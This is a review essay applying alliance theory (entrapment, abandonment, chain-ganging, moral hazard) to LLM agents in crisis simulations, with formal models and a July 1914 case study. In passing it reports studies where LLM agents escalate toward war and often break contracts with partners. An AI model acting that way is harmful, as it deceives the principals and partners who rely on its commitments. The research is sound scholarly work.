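# Entrapment and abandonment among allied AI agents in escalating crises

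## Allies, agents and crises: the background

Having an ally carries two opposite risks: entrapment, in which the ally's reckless conduct pulls its partner into a fight the partner would rather have avoided, and abandonment, in which the ally fails to help when the partner needs it. Political scientists developed both ideas to explain how states behave. Researchers now place AI systems in the roles of states, players and negotiators, so they can study whether the same risks arise among these systems.

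A simple crisis can involve both entrapment and abandonment. Agent A has promised to help agent B if anyone attacks it. B has a long quarrel with its neighbour C and seizes a disputed island, partly because it expects A to support it. C mobilises and demands the island back. A can fight beside B over an island it has no stake in. It can stay out, on the ground that B started the crisis, and leave B to face C alone. It can also tell B that no help will come unless B returns the island, which works only if B believes the threat and C is willing to wait. A's choice will depend on what it expects B to do next, just as B's decision to seize the island depended partly on what it expected A to do.

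### Alliances and teams

In an alliance, parties with partly different interests promise to help one another in a conflict with a third party. States usually write the promise into a treaty, and they made more than five hundred such treaties between 1815 and 2003, most of them defensive. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, say that states sign them because an ally adds fighting power if war comes and because the signature may deter an attack. Both benefits are weaker when a partner's reliability is in doubt.

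A team differs from an alliance in that its members have a common interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) limits that term to agents that rank every possible outcome in the same order. Two contestants for the same prize don't have a common interest, because each wants to be the one who wins it. Strictly, neither do two players on the same football side if each would also like to score the winning goal. Agents with identical goals can still fail through miscoordination, as when two drivers trying to avoid a crash swerve the same way. But if they can talk, they can easily prevent this by having one announce its move and the others adapt to it. None of them would gain by lying or deviating, so they don't need promises.

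Some arithmetic shows where a promise does matter. Let *v* be what saving B is worth to A, *c* the cost to A of fighting, and *r* the cost to A of breaking its word, for instance in the trust of its other partners. A fights if *v* + *r* is greater than *c*. If *v* alone exceeds *c*, A would have fought without any treaty. If *c* exceeds *v* + *r*, A will break its word, and B was wrong to rely on it. The promise changes A's choice only in the band between:

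*v* < *c* < *v* + *r*

With *v* = 4, *c* = 6 and *r* = 3, A would stay out if it were free to, but it fights because it is an ally. It ends the crisis two points worse off than if it had never signed. In exchange for signing, it got B's matching promise and the chance that the alliance would deter C from moving at all. On a team, B's gain is also A's, so A helps whenever help is worth its cost to the pair. A promise that forced A to help in any other case would hurt both of them.

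### LLM agents and their principals

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict and produce language. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. It becomes an LLM agent when a surrounding program gives it a goal, a memory and a set of actions, carries out the action it chooses, and prompts it again with the result. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a study of simulated coalition talks, lists the usual parts of such an agent as profile, memory, planning and action.

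Most of these parts are plain text. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) simulated the two World Wars and ancient China's Warring States period, describing each country under six headings: leadership, military capability, resources, historical background, key policy and public morale. The agent for Britain received a few lines on its constitutional monarchy, its 530,000 soldiers and its navy, the strongest in the world. The agent's national interest consists of those lines and whatever the model associates with them.

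The design of an agent's memory also affects which promises it can see. Hua and colleagues found that the full record of many countries talking at once would overwhelm the agents, so they kept only the last round's messages. They kept formal acts, such as alliances and declarations of war, on a running record, which the program turned into a short paragraph for each new prompt. An agent therefore still sees a treaty in later rounds, but no longer sees the message in which a partner gave an informal assurance two rounds ago.

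The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the island crisis, A might be a government, or it might be software that a defence ministry runs. If A is software, the ministry is the principal and the promise is the ministry's. The distinction between agent and principal matters because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, agents aligned with their own principals can still end up in conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

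### One turn of a crisis simulation

A crisis simulation is a turn-based exercise in which agents or people play the parties to a dispute and choose actions ranging from concession to war. Later work most often follows the design that Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, although the models they tested are long out of date. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, builds directly on that design.

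Eight agents each play a fictional nation named after a colour. At the start of each turn, the program gives each agent a prompt that assigns its role as a military and foreign-policy decision-maker and describes all eight nations. The prompt also lists past actions, except those private to other nations, and the latest changes in quantities such as military capacity and trade. The agents are told that the other nations are also under AI control and that their actions will have real-world consequences, but not that they are in a simulation.

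Each agent replies with up to 250 words of private reasoning and then its moves. It may send any number of messages, to one nation or to the whole world, and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. A fixed table then determines how the moves change the numbers. For example, a full invasion lowers the attacker's military capacity by three points and the victim's by five. A separate language model, which plays no nation, summarizes how the moves have changed the world. The program then reveals the turn's actions, messages and consequences together and adds them to the next day's prompts. The run ends after fourteen days.

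Other designs change parts of the loop. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of models lead rival nuclear powers and required each model, every turn, to assess the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then decide. Each decision consisted of a public signal of intent and an actual move, which did not have to match. Payne recorded both, so readers can compare what a model announced with what it did, as any test of promise-keeping requires. Payne also replaced the narrating model with a formula in which the side that escalates further gains ground. Hua and colleagues gave every country a "secretary" agent, which checked each plan for logic and stopped the country from accepting an alliance that nobody had offered it.

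In one of the simpler experiments, described in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose from preset actions over several rounds and justify their choices, then compared the answers with people's. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports another, in which the designers scripted nine rounds of rising tension and the model made only the tenth decision. This design leaves out the interaction between agents, but it also rules out the model's earlier actions as an explanation for its final choice.

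### Escalation as movement along a scale

A crisis escalates when the parties move up a scale of actions ordered by severity. The image of a ladder comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose ladder had 44 rungs. Payne's has 30, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and Payne gives the models only verbal descriptions of the rungs, without numbers that they could simply try to maximise. The scale in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* runs from 0 (a pass) to 10 (a nuclear launch), with conventional military operations at 6 to 8.

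Rivera and colleagues sorted their 27 actions into six classes and gave each class a score of 2<sup>x</sup> − 4, where *x* runs from 1 to 6. The gaps between scores widen as the classes become more severe because most scholars regard the step from conventional to nuclear force as far more serious than the step from words to sanctions.

| Class of action | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 | Start peace negotiations; disarm |
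| Status quo | 0 | Wait; send a message |
| Posturing | 4 | Form an alliance; share intelligence; supply weapons |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 | Restrict trade; attack infrastructure by computer |
| Violent escalation | 28 | Blockade supplies; invade |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 | Tactical nuclear strike; full nuclear attack |

A nation's escalation score for a turn is the sum over the actions it took.

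Strategists call this vertical escalation, a rise in the scale and magnitude of violence. Alliances also bring horizontal escalation, in which a conflict spreads to new parties. A severity scale registers this spread only indirectly. If A blockades C to rescue B, A scores 28, the same as for a blockade motivated by greed. If A waits while C overruns B, A scores 0. An agent that keeps a promise to defend its ally can therefore look more dangerous than one that deserts its ally, and a low score is not evidence that an agent is a reliable ally.

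Forming an alliance in this design raises a nation's political stability and "soft power" by only one point each, and the published rules do not require the nation to fight for its partner.

### Three ways for AI agents to be allied

The phrase "allied AI agents" covers three situations, and evidence from one does not carry over automatically to the others.

Agents may play allied states. In the study closest to the textbook case, by Hua and colleagues, country agents can privately request a mutual-defence alliance, accept or reject one, make it public, and betray it. The more recent *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) has eight models take the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in the dispute over Greenland. The threat comes from inside the alliance. The strongest member presses a weaker one for territory, and each of the others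 has reason to hope that somebody else will face the consequences of objecting. Payne also includes a scenario about alliance leadership, in which three allies will reconsider their commitments if the leader backs down. No model plays those allies, which are only described in a prompt, and Payne lists alliance dynamics among the subjects for future work.

Agents may also ally as players in a game. The usual choice is Diplomacy, a board game in which the powers of pre-1914 Europe negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Agreements are not binding. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents agents in a strategy game with diplomatic messages proposing alliances and joint military action in the language of "we" and "our". Games are convenient for research because the rules fix what each player wants, whereas in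 a role-play the researcher has to infer from a paragraph of description how much Britain should care about Belgium. The drawback is that Diplomacy players expect betrayal, so a broken pact may show only that the agent has understood the game.

Finally, agents may act in the world for principals who have an agreement with one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, expect growing numbers of AI assistants to act for users, and warn that agents that serve their principals competently can still produce poor results for everyone. The closest experiments concern commerce. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) places LLM agents as customer and supplier under a contract that either can break, and reports that they often break it. A supply contract is not an alliance, because there is no third party to fight,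 but it is fragile for the same reason, since one side must rely on the other when the other would gain by leaving.

The stakes differ by setting. A model playing Britain in a simulation loses nothing if Britain falls, and a model playing Diplomacy loses only a game. When an agent acts for a real ministry or firm, the principal can lose money, territory or lives, and the agent's conduct may also damage the principal's reputation with all its other partners.

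### What there is to find out

In all three settings, the question is whether such agents follow a partner into a war they had reason to avoid, or desert that partner early, and whether they do so for the reasons alliance theory gives. Alliance theory, especially the political scientist Glenn Snyder's version, traces both outcomes to what allies fear from each other. Agents' reasons are harder to establish than their behavior, because an LLM agent can do either of these things for reasons unrelated to alliances.

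When A joins B's war, its reason may be unclear. A may have judged that losing B as an ally would be worse than fighting, or it may be a model that escalates in any crisis, with or without a partner. It may also recognise the crisis as resembling 1914 and repeat the history it learned in training. Hua and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by changing country names and altering some facts. Desertion is also ambiguous. A may have judged that B's quarrel was not worth a war, it may no longer have the promise in its memory, or its training may have left it reluctant to choose violence for anyone's sake.

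It is also unclear what such behaviour represents. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) disclaims any aim of showing that LLM behaviour directly mirrors that of human decision-makers or states. For agents that may one day act on a promise themselves, how they behave matters more than whether they resemble people or states. The evidence on this has a large gap, since no published experiment appears to give LLM agents a mutual-defence promise and then vary its terms while keeping the rest of the crisis the same.

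## The trade-off between being dragged in and being left alone

An experiment that varied the terms of a defence promise would need a theory of which terms matter. For states, the standard theory is Glenn Snyder's. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) argued that a state which protects itself from either entrapment or abandonment usually exposes itself to the other. Snyder believed that Michael Mandelbaum had been the first to use the two ideas, in *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981). Snyder added the link between them, and later developed the theory at book length in *Alliance Politics* (1997), which examines European alliances from 1879 to 1914 and twenty-two episodes of bargaining between partners.

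### Snyder's premises

The argument starts from an older idea, the security dilemma. States have no government above them to enforce agreements, and the steps one state takes to make itself safer, such as buying weapons, tend to make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that rivals cooperate more easily when misplaced trust does them little harm and when defence has the advantage over attack.

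Snyder extended the idea from rivals to allies on three assumptions. No state is aggressive, but none can be sure of the others' intentions. The states are roughly equal in military strength. War moves too fast to form a defensive alliance after it has begun, which Snyder thought was true of Europe from about 1870 but not of earlier, slower wars. Snyder also treated each state as a single rational actor and left out domestic politics.

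On these assumptions, every state has a reason to find an ally early. If no states allied, they would all be about as safe as if they all did, and would owe nothing to anyone. But a state that stays out while its neighbours pair off may have to face a pair of them alone. So they all ally, the new blocs confront each other, and nobody is much safer than before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does what is best for itself whatever the others do, and they all end up worse off than they could have been. Snyder allowed that an alliance does serve its purpose when it is against a state that has openly shown it means to expand.

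After signing a treaty, each ally must still decide how firmly to commit itself and whether to back its partner in a particular quarrel, while the partner remains free to leave. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, an article on the ethics of breaking defence pacts, restates the trade-off that results. If A keeps its distance from B's disputes, B comes to doubt A and looks for a more dependable partner, which makes A more likely to be alone when its own crisis comes. If A backs B in everything, B no longer doubts A and has less reason to leave, but it also has less reason to avoid a fight that it expects A to share. Rubin treats the trade-off as strict, so that reducing the risk of abandonment always increases the risk of entrapment, and vice versa.

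### One move, two games

Snyder divided A's problem into two games that A plays at once. In the alliance game, A supports B or withholds support. In the adversary game, A stands firm against C or conciliates it. Zagare and Kilgour (2006) write in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* that, in game-theory terms, cooperating in one game generally means defecting in the other. In the island crisis, A can hardly back B's seizure and also conciliate C.

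| What A does | Result in the alliance game | Result in the adversary game |
|---|---|---|
| Supports B and stands firm against C | B is less likely to leave, but has more reason to take risks | C may back down, or may feel threatened and arm |
| Withholds support from B and conciliates C | B has reason to be careful, but also to look for another partner | Tension may ease, or C may see weakness and demand more |

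In the adversary game, the result depends on what C wants. If C is content with things as they are, conciliation works and firmness needlessly alarms it. If C means to expand, firmness may stop it and conciliation invites the next demand. A has to choose without knowing which kind of opponent it faces. In the alliance game, the same choice by A can make B both more loyal and more reckless.

A move that A makes in one game also affects the other. A may back B firmly only to keep B from leaving, but C sees a tighter coalition and arms against it. As tension rises, A needs B more and so commits itself further. Snyder found this pattern in British policy in the decade before 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, realised that Britain's ever closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. Grey could do little about it, because an attempt to reassure Germany might have led France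 and Russia to abandon Britain.

The two games also call for opposite kinds of promise. A deters its opponent, C, by threatening to use force, so a firm, explicit promise to defend its ally, B, gives it more leverage. But A restrains B by threatening to withhold that force, which is easier if the promise is weak and ambiguous. A might try to keep leverage over both by expressing doubts to B in private and resolve to C in public, but diplomatic channels leak, which limits how far the two messages can differ.

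A is therefore trying to restrain B without alienating it and to deter C without provoking it. Snyder thought a consistent policy was the least likely to be misread, whether that meant supporting the ally and warning the opponent or restraining the ally and conciliating the opponent. Mixing the two could produce a better outcome than either, but also a worse one. Grey tried a mixture in July 1914, when he refused to promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral and also refused to give France and Russia a guarantee. *Understanding the Design of Security Commitments* counts Snyder among the scholars who fault this policy, which may have misled both sides about what Britain would do. Snyder also noted that historians disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have prevented the war. Grey eventually warned Germany plainly, but too late to affect its decisions.

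### What shifts the balance

A's best answer to the dilemma depends first on how much it needs the alliance. Snyder called a state directly dependent if it needs its partner's help to defend itself, and indirectly dependent if it can defend itself but needs to keep a rival from absorbing the partner. The European members of NATO depended directly on the United States. The United States could defend itself without them, but its interest in containing Soviet power made it indirectly dependent on them. The balance of dependence between partners also affects which one has to give way. Before 1914, that balance favoured Russia over France and France over Britain. France therefore strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more, and its ties with Britain by getting Britain to promise more.

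A state depends more on its allies when it has no others to turn to. Snyder argued that in a multipolar system, with several great powers of similar weight, allies can change sides, so each has to indulge its partners to keep them. In the bipolar system of the Cold War, by contrast, Western Europe's security required alignment with the United States whatever the two thought of each other. Neither had much reason to fear that the other would leave, so they could disagree openly about how to handle the Soviet Union. Snyder considered this a major reason that quarrels within NATO persisted.

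A's stake in the dispute is separate from its need for B as an ally. If A has its own reasons for wanting B to hold the island, it both loses and gains something from a war over it. A war is nearly all loss for A if it has no interest in the island. The dilemma is hardest when a state needs its ally badly and cares little about the ally's quarrel. Zagare and Kilgour place Britain in this position in 1914, because it had no real interest in the Balkans, where the crisis began, but had to consider what would follow if it abandoned France.

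An explicitly worded promise leaves the promisor less room to refuse. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) cites a very explicit treaty from 1656, in which Brandenburg pledged France 2,400 men and 600 horses, and France pledged 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return. The paper summarises Snyder's later theory as a bargain over wording, in which a state that mainly fears entrapment uses its bargaining power to get a loose agreement and one that mainly fears abandonment uses it to get a firm one. The side that needs the alliance less, given its other options, has more bargaining power.

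Leppo's 2025 dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, traces such a bargain in the 1951 defence treaty between the United States and the Philippines. Washington was wary of Philippine instability and wanted a vague text, while Manila could not defend itself and pressed for a precise one. Manila obtained a firmer guarantee than Washington had wanted to give, partly by dropping its demands for larger reparations from Japan. In a survey experiment with students at the University of Georgia, Leppo also found that participants expected a state's reputation to suffer more if it violated a precise agreement than a vague one. This supports the idea that a treaty's wording constrains the states that sign it, although students judging a scenario may not think as a cabinet deciding on war would.

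But vagueness does not always protect the promisor. *How to entrap your protector* uses the Ottoman Empire's entrapment of Britain before the Crimean War to argue that entrapment is most likely to succeed when the arrangement is informal, the commitment has no clear cut-off point, and the smaller ally is valuable in a contest with other powers. A vague promise makes it easier for A to refuse at the outset, but once A has begun to help, it has no agreed point at which to stop. "Explicitness" therefore covers both how certain the help is and how clearly the obligation ends. More certain help can raise the risk of entrapment, while a clearer end to the obligation can lower it. Conditional promises reduce the risk in this second way, by specifying when the obligation no longer applies.

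A partner's past conduct is evidence of what it will do next. Leppo lists prior alliance violations and general peacefulness among the criteria states use to judge a prospective ally. Violations bear on the risk of abandonment and peacefulness on the risk of entrapment, so a partner can have a good record on one and a bad record on the other. A's own record also matters. If A failed B in the last crisis, a second refusal is more likely to drive B away, so A is under more pressure to help. German policy before the First World War fits this reasoning. Zagare and Kilgour recount that Germany abandoned Austria during the Balkan crisis of 1913 and gave it unconditional support, the "blank cheque", in 1914. The sequence alone cannot prove that the earlier refusal caused the later support.

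### A worked example

Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. The formula below is an illustration and does not come from Snyder. Let *s* be the strength of A's commitment to B, from 0 (no promise) to 1 (unconditional support). Let *D*<sub>a</sub> be the damage to A if B abandons it, and *D*<sub>e</sub> the damage if B entraps it. A's expected loss is

*L*(*s*) = 0.4(1 − *s*)*D*<sub>a</sub> + 0.3*s*²*D*<sub>e</sub>

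The chance of abandonment falls steadily from 40% to zero as A's commitment, *s*, rises from 0 to 1. The chance of entrapment rises from zero to 30%, slowly at first and then faster, because it depends on the square of *s*. A small increase in *s* lowers A's expected loss from abandonment at a rate of 0.4*D*<sub>a</sub> per unit of *s* and raises its expected loss from entrapment at a rate of 0.6*sD*<sub>e</sub>. The total expected loss is smallest where these rates are equal, at *s* = (2/3)(*D*<sub>a</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>), or at *s* = 1 if that value exceeds 1.

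| Case | *D*<sub>a</sub> | *D*<sub>e</sub> | Best *s* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 100 | 1/3 | 16.7 |
| Abandonment twice as damaging | 100 | 100 | 2/3 | 26.7 |
| Entrapment twice as damaging | 50 | 200 | 1/6 | 18.3 |

In the starting case, A's expected loss is 20 if it promises nothing and 30 if it promises everything. A limited commitment has a lower expected loss than either, and leaves A with a 27% chance of abandonment and a 3% chance of entrapment.

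In the second case, state A has come to depend more on its ally B, for instance because it has lost its other allies. A doubles its commitment, which halves the chance of abandonment to 13% but quadruples the chance of entrapment, also to 13%. A is still worse off than before, because greater dependence is itself a disadvantage. In the third case, B has started a dispute with a more dangerous enemy, or over something that matters less to A. A halves its commitment, which reduces the chance of entrapment to below 1%, and accepts a one-in-three chance that B will leave.

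The two damages affect A's best commitment only through their ratio. If both double, A's loss doubles but its best commitment stays the same. B's character affects the other two numbers. If B has attractive offers from elsewhere, the 0.4 would be higher and A should commit more. If B is reckless, the 0.3 would be higher and A should commit less.

The case for a partial promise depends on the squared term. If the risk of entrapment rose linearly with *s*, A's best choice would almost always be to promise either nothing or everything. The squared term assumes that the first steps of commitment add little danger and the last ones add a lot, which is plausible if B becomes reckless only once it is nearly certain of support.

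### Must the two risks trade off?

The formula holds the danger from C fixed, but a firm promise may also make C less likely to start a crisis. Suppose that commitment prevents up to four-fifths of crises, so that the expected loss becomes (1 − 0.8*s*)*L*(*s*). With the starting damages, A's loss then falls steadily as the promise becomes firmer, from 20 with no promise to 6 with an unconditional one. Above *s* = 5/6, a firmer promise lowers the chances of both abandonment and entrapment, because crises become rarer faster than A becomes more likely to be involved in them. If commitment prevents at most a fifth of crises, the trade-off remains and the best *s* is about 0.39, slightly above the original 1/3.

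Benson and colleagues built a formal model of how such deterrence could work. Two countries that a challenger might threaten promise each other aid. If the challenger makes a threat, its target can give up a share *x* of what is at stake, or fight. The challenger wins a war with probability *p* and pays a cost *k*. The target pays a cost *c*, which only the target knows, and receives aid worth *θ* from its ally. It prefers to fight when

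1 − *p* − *c* + *θ* > 1 − *x*, which is the same as *c* < *x* − *p* + *θ*

More aid therefore makes the target willing to fight in cases where it would otherwise have given in. This is moral hazard, the greater willingness to take risks that comes with insurance, and Snyder saw it as a danger. But the challenger can foresee it. The challenger gains *x* if the target surrenders, but only *p* − *k* if the target fights. With *x* = 0.5, *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.4, again as an illustration, surrender is worth 0.5 to the challenger and war is worth −0.1, so it does better to make no threat once the chance of resistance passes five in six. There is then no war, and the ally never has to send the aid.

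The mechanism works only for some payoffs. If *k* is 0.2 instead of 0.4, war is worth 0.1 to the challenger, which will then make the threat however likely the target is to resist. The promise of aid then causes more wars without deterring the challenger. Benson and colleagues also assume that allies keep their promises, to isolate the effect of moral hazard, so their model shows how a promise can make entrapment easier but excludes abandonment.

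Zagare and Kilgour explain why the challenger should believe the promise. Following the political scientist Timothy Crawford, they criticize Snyder for artificially separating the alliance and adversary games, and they combine the two in one game with a Challenger, a Protégé and a Defender. The Challenger may make a demand, the Protégé may resist it, and the Defender then decides whether to help. If the Defender refuses, the Protégé has to give in, and may also end the alliance. In their numerical example, war is worth 1 to the Defender, a defeat for the Protégé is worth 2 if the alliance survives, and the same defeat is worth 0 if the Protégé leaves. If the Protégé would leave with probability *q*, refusing to help is worth 2(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than the value of war when *q* is above one half. The Defender will then certainly help, and the Challenger, knowing this, makes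 no demand.

The Protégé's readiness to abandon the Defender therefore makes the Defender's promise believable, and the dilemma disappears. When the Protégé is less likely to leave, the Defender does best to keep its support uncertain. This uncertainty sometimes restrains the ally and deters the opponent, but it always fails against a challenger that would rather fight than back down in a confrontation. Zagare and Kilgour classify the Germany of 1914 as such a challenger.

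Snyder accepted that supporting the ally while warning the opponent "may well keep the peace", but at the risk of making the opponent more hostile. The result depends on what C wants, which A cannot know. If C was only afraid, A's firmness will confirm its fear, and C will arm or look for allies. A will then depend more on B and enter the next crisis in a worse position. Neither formal model covers this case, because both describe a single confrontation with a challenger that wants to take something. They show that the trade-off does not always hold, contrary to Rubin's strict version, but they do not refute Snyder's account of what happens when states misjudge each other over many years.

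There is historical evidence for both positions. In 1879, Germany made a defensive alliance with Austria–Hungary, partly to discourage a Russian challenge and partly to encourage Austria to settle its dispute with Russia over the Balkans. Zagare and Kilgour count the policy a success because all three empires had formed a league by 1881. But Leppo found that, among bilateral defence pacts made since the Second World War, deeper alliances, those with more precise terms and closer military integration, were associated with a higher likelihood of conflict. This correlation could arise because deep alliances embolden their members or because states sign them when they already expect trouble.

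An ally also has options besides giving more or less support. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker allies often act as conflict managers in a crisis. They coordinate policy with their partner, seek help from the international community and offer the adversary inducements to return to negotiations. If this averts the war, it also averts both entrapment and abandonment. But the stronger partner may interpret these efforts as a sign of weakening loyalty, even though, on Peh and colleagues' account, the weaker ally makes them because it wants to keep the alliance.

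## What counts as entrapment

A state may fight beside an ally without having been entrapped. It may have wanted the war, feared that its ally's defeat would endanger it, or kept a promise to an ally that did nothing wrong. A count of every war fought alongside an ally would include these cases, so any estimate of how often entrapment happens depends on the definition.

### Entanglement and entrapment

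Tongfi Kim distinguished entrapment from entanglement in *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (2011). For Kim, entanglement occurs when an alliance compels a state to help its ally in a costly and unprofitable venture. Entrapment is entanglement that the ally causes by adopting a risky or aggressive policy that the alliance agreement did not provide for. If C attacks B without provocation and A fights only because it promised to defend B, A is entangled but not entrapped. If B first seizes an island and A then has to fight C over it, A is entrapped.

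Some scholars define entrapment more narrowly. In *Ally provocateur*, Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) say that an ally entraps its partner only if it starts a war and the partner joins unwillingly, so aggressive bargaining alone does not count. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, a RAND Corporation review of the evidence by Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), adds that the commitment itself must have emboldened the ally. On that definition, B does not entrap A if B would have seized the island without A's commitment.

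Kim's broader definition suits a state deciding whether to keep a promise, because the war will do it the same harm whether its partner became reckless or always was. The stricter definition matters more to a state drafting a promise, because careful wording can remove an incentive to take risks but cannot change an ally that would take them anyway.

A government can always break its word, so "unwillingly" also needs explaining. Benson, Bentley and Ray report two explanations from earlier work for why a government might fight anyway. It may value the survival of the alliance more than it fears the losses it would suffer in the war, or it may want to stop its ally from moving to another camp. In both cases the government chooses to fight, and is unwilling only in the sense that it would have preferred its ally not to force that choice on it.

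### Chain-ganging

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (not Glenn Snyder) described another route into an ally's war in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990). In chain-ganging, a whole alliance goes to war because the defeat of one member would endanger the rest. Christensen and Snyder expected this among several great powers of similar strength when leaders believe attacking is easier than defending, because an ally might then collapse before help arrives. When leaders think defending is easier, they expect the ally to hold out for a while and are tempted to pass the buck, leaving the burden to others. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* gives the usual examples of chain-ganging before the First World War and buck-passing in the 1930s.

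Chain-ganging can happen without a reckless ally, and perhaps even without a treaty. If B's defeat would leave A alone against a stronger enemy, A would lose more by letting B fall than by fighting, so it would have to rescue B even if the two had never signed anything.

### Moral hazard without a war

Moral hazard is the extra risk B takes because A has promised to help, and it arises before A has to decide anything. It can lead to entrapment, but it can also end with B getting more of what it wants.

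Suppose B and C are in dispute over something worth 1, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B has a 0.4 chance of winning alone, so war is worth 0.3 to B and 0.5 to C. Both would rather settle than fight if B gets between 0.3 and 0.5. If A's help raises B's chance of winning to 0.7, that range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8, and B will reject the 0.4 it used to accept. If C believes A will fight, C gives way and there is no war. If C doubts it, C refuses and B goes to war. A has to choose whether to fight only in this second case. Benson, Bentley and Ray cite Yuen (2009), who argued that alliance commitments may produce aggressive bargaining with little or no effect on the chance of war.

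Benson, Bentley and Ray looked for moral hazard in records from 1816 to 2000. For each year, they took pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, and checked whether one started a militarised dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. They also recorded which states were "revisionist", meaning that they had publicly called for a change in the status quo, and which had allies that had promised support even if the other side did not attack first.

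| Potential initiator | Had an unconditional promise | Had no such promise |
|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Started a dispute in 109 of 159 cases (69%) | 1,505 of 3,067 (49%) |
| Not revisionist | 21 of 10,294 (0.2%) | 564 of 174,806 (0.3%) |

The promise made no visible difference to states that were content with the status quo. Revisionist states with an unconditional promise started disputes more often than those without one. In the study's full statistical model, which adjusts for factors such as relative power, their odds of starting a dispute were about 1.9 times those of revisionist states with no deterrent pledge. With a conditional promise, the odds were only about 1.1 times as high.

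These figures are evidence of moral hazard, but they do not measure entrapment. A threat counts as a dispute, and the data do not show whether the ally ever had to fight. The comparison also uses only 159 cases, and governments may give unconditional promises when they expect trouble or sympathise with their ally's aims.

Benson (2011), in *Unpacking Alliances*, found that a state was 249% more likely to start a conflict if it belonged to an alliance that promised unconditional support for changing the status quo. One example is the 1939 Pact of Steel, in which Germany and Italy promised each other full military support in any war. Benson expects states to sign such pacts when they agree about what they want. Partners who agree to attack together fight for their own reasons, so the wars that follow are not entrapment unless their aims later diverge.

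### The counterfactual test

Two questions separate these cases. Would A have fought without the promise? Did B's conduct cause the crisis?

| Pattern | Would A have fought without the promise? | Did B's conduct cause the crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| War for A's own reasons | Yes | Either |
| Chain-ganging | Probably, because A cannot afford B's defeat | Either |
| Entanglement without entrapment | No | No |
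| Entrapment | No | Yes |
| Moral hazard without entrapment | A does not have to fight | B takes more risks, but no war follows |

The question of what A would have done without its promise is ambiguous. If A had never made the promise, B might never have seized the island, or C might have attacked years earlier, and there would be no comparable crisis to judge. It is better to imagine A facing the same crisis on the same day, with the same interests but no obligation. The stricter definition, under which the promise must have emboldened B, needs a separate comparison with what B would have done earlier if it had expected no help.

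Nobody can observe either alternative, so historians rely on indirect evidence, such as the reasons A's leaders gave one another in private, what A did when a country it had no treaty with was in similar trouble, and whether A tried to hold B back. Attempted restraint is especially useful evidence because a government that wants a war has little reason to talk its ally out of one.

### July 1914

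On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia but risked war with Russia, Serbia's protector, so it first asked whether Germany would support it. On 5 and 6 July the Kaiser and the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised full support, which became known as the "blank cheque". Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later. Russia mobilised, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August.

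Germany had no obligation to support what Austria was planning, although the case looks like entrapment because Austria's conduct did much to cause the crisis. Their treaty of 1879 required Germany to help if Russia attacked Austria, but did not cover an Austrian attack on Serbia. The Triple Alliance, which added Italy in 1882, was no broader. Benson notes that it applied only to unprovoked attacks and left each member to judge whether its ally had provoked the conflict. In 1914 Italy judged that Austria had provoked it, and stayed neutral.

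Germany could have refused to support an Austrian attack on Serbia. Instead, it gave Austria a new and wider promise, knowing what Austria meant to do with it, and then urged Austria to act quickly. Austria had asked before it moved, which suggests that the answer mattered to its decision. The blank cheque did encourage Austria to take risks, but Germany had accepted those risks in advance, so it could not claim that Austria had entrapped it.

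Historians disagree about Germany's motives. Some argue that its leaders wanted a war with Russia before Russian rearmament made one unwinnable, in which case Germany fought for its own reasons. Others stress its fear that Austria, its only dependable great-power ally, would decline or collapse, which is closer to chain-ganging. A third view is that Germany gambled that Russia would stay out, and lost. If any of these views is right, Germany did not fight mainly because it had signed a treaty.

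The best evidence for entrapment comes from the last days of July 1914. The Kaiser proposed that Austria stop at Belgrade and negotiate, and Bethmann Hollweg warned Vienna that Germany would not let itself be drawn into a world war by an ally that ignored its advice. Austria did not stop, but Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was meanwhile urging it to mobilise against Russia, so it was getting conflicting advice from Germany. Part of the German government had lost control of a danger that the government as a whole had helped to create. This is better described as moral hazard that Germany encouraged than as entrapment.

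France was in a different position because it was allied to Russia, and Germany's war plan called for defeating France before turning east. A war that began in the Balkans therefore reached France within days. Chain-ganging describes this better than entrapment does, because Germany attacked France before France had to decide whether to honour its treaty. So the same war can be a different case for each country in it. If AI agents replay July 1914 and the German agent joins the war, this does not by itself show that the agent was entrapped.

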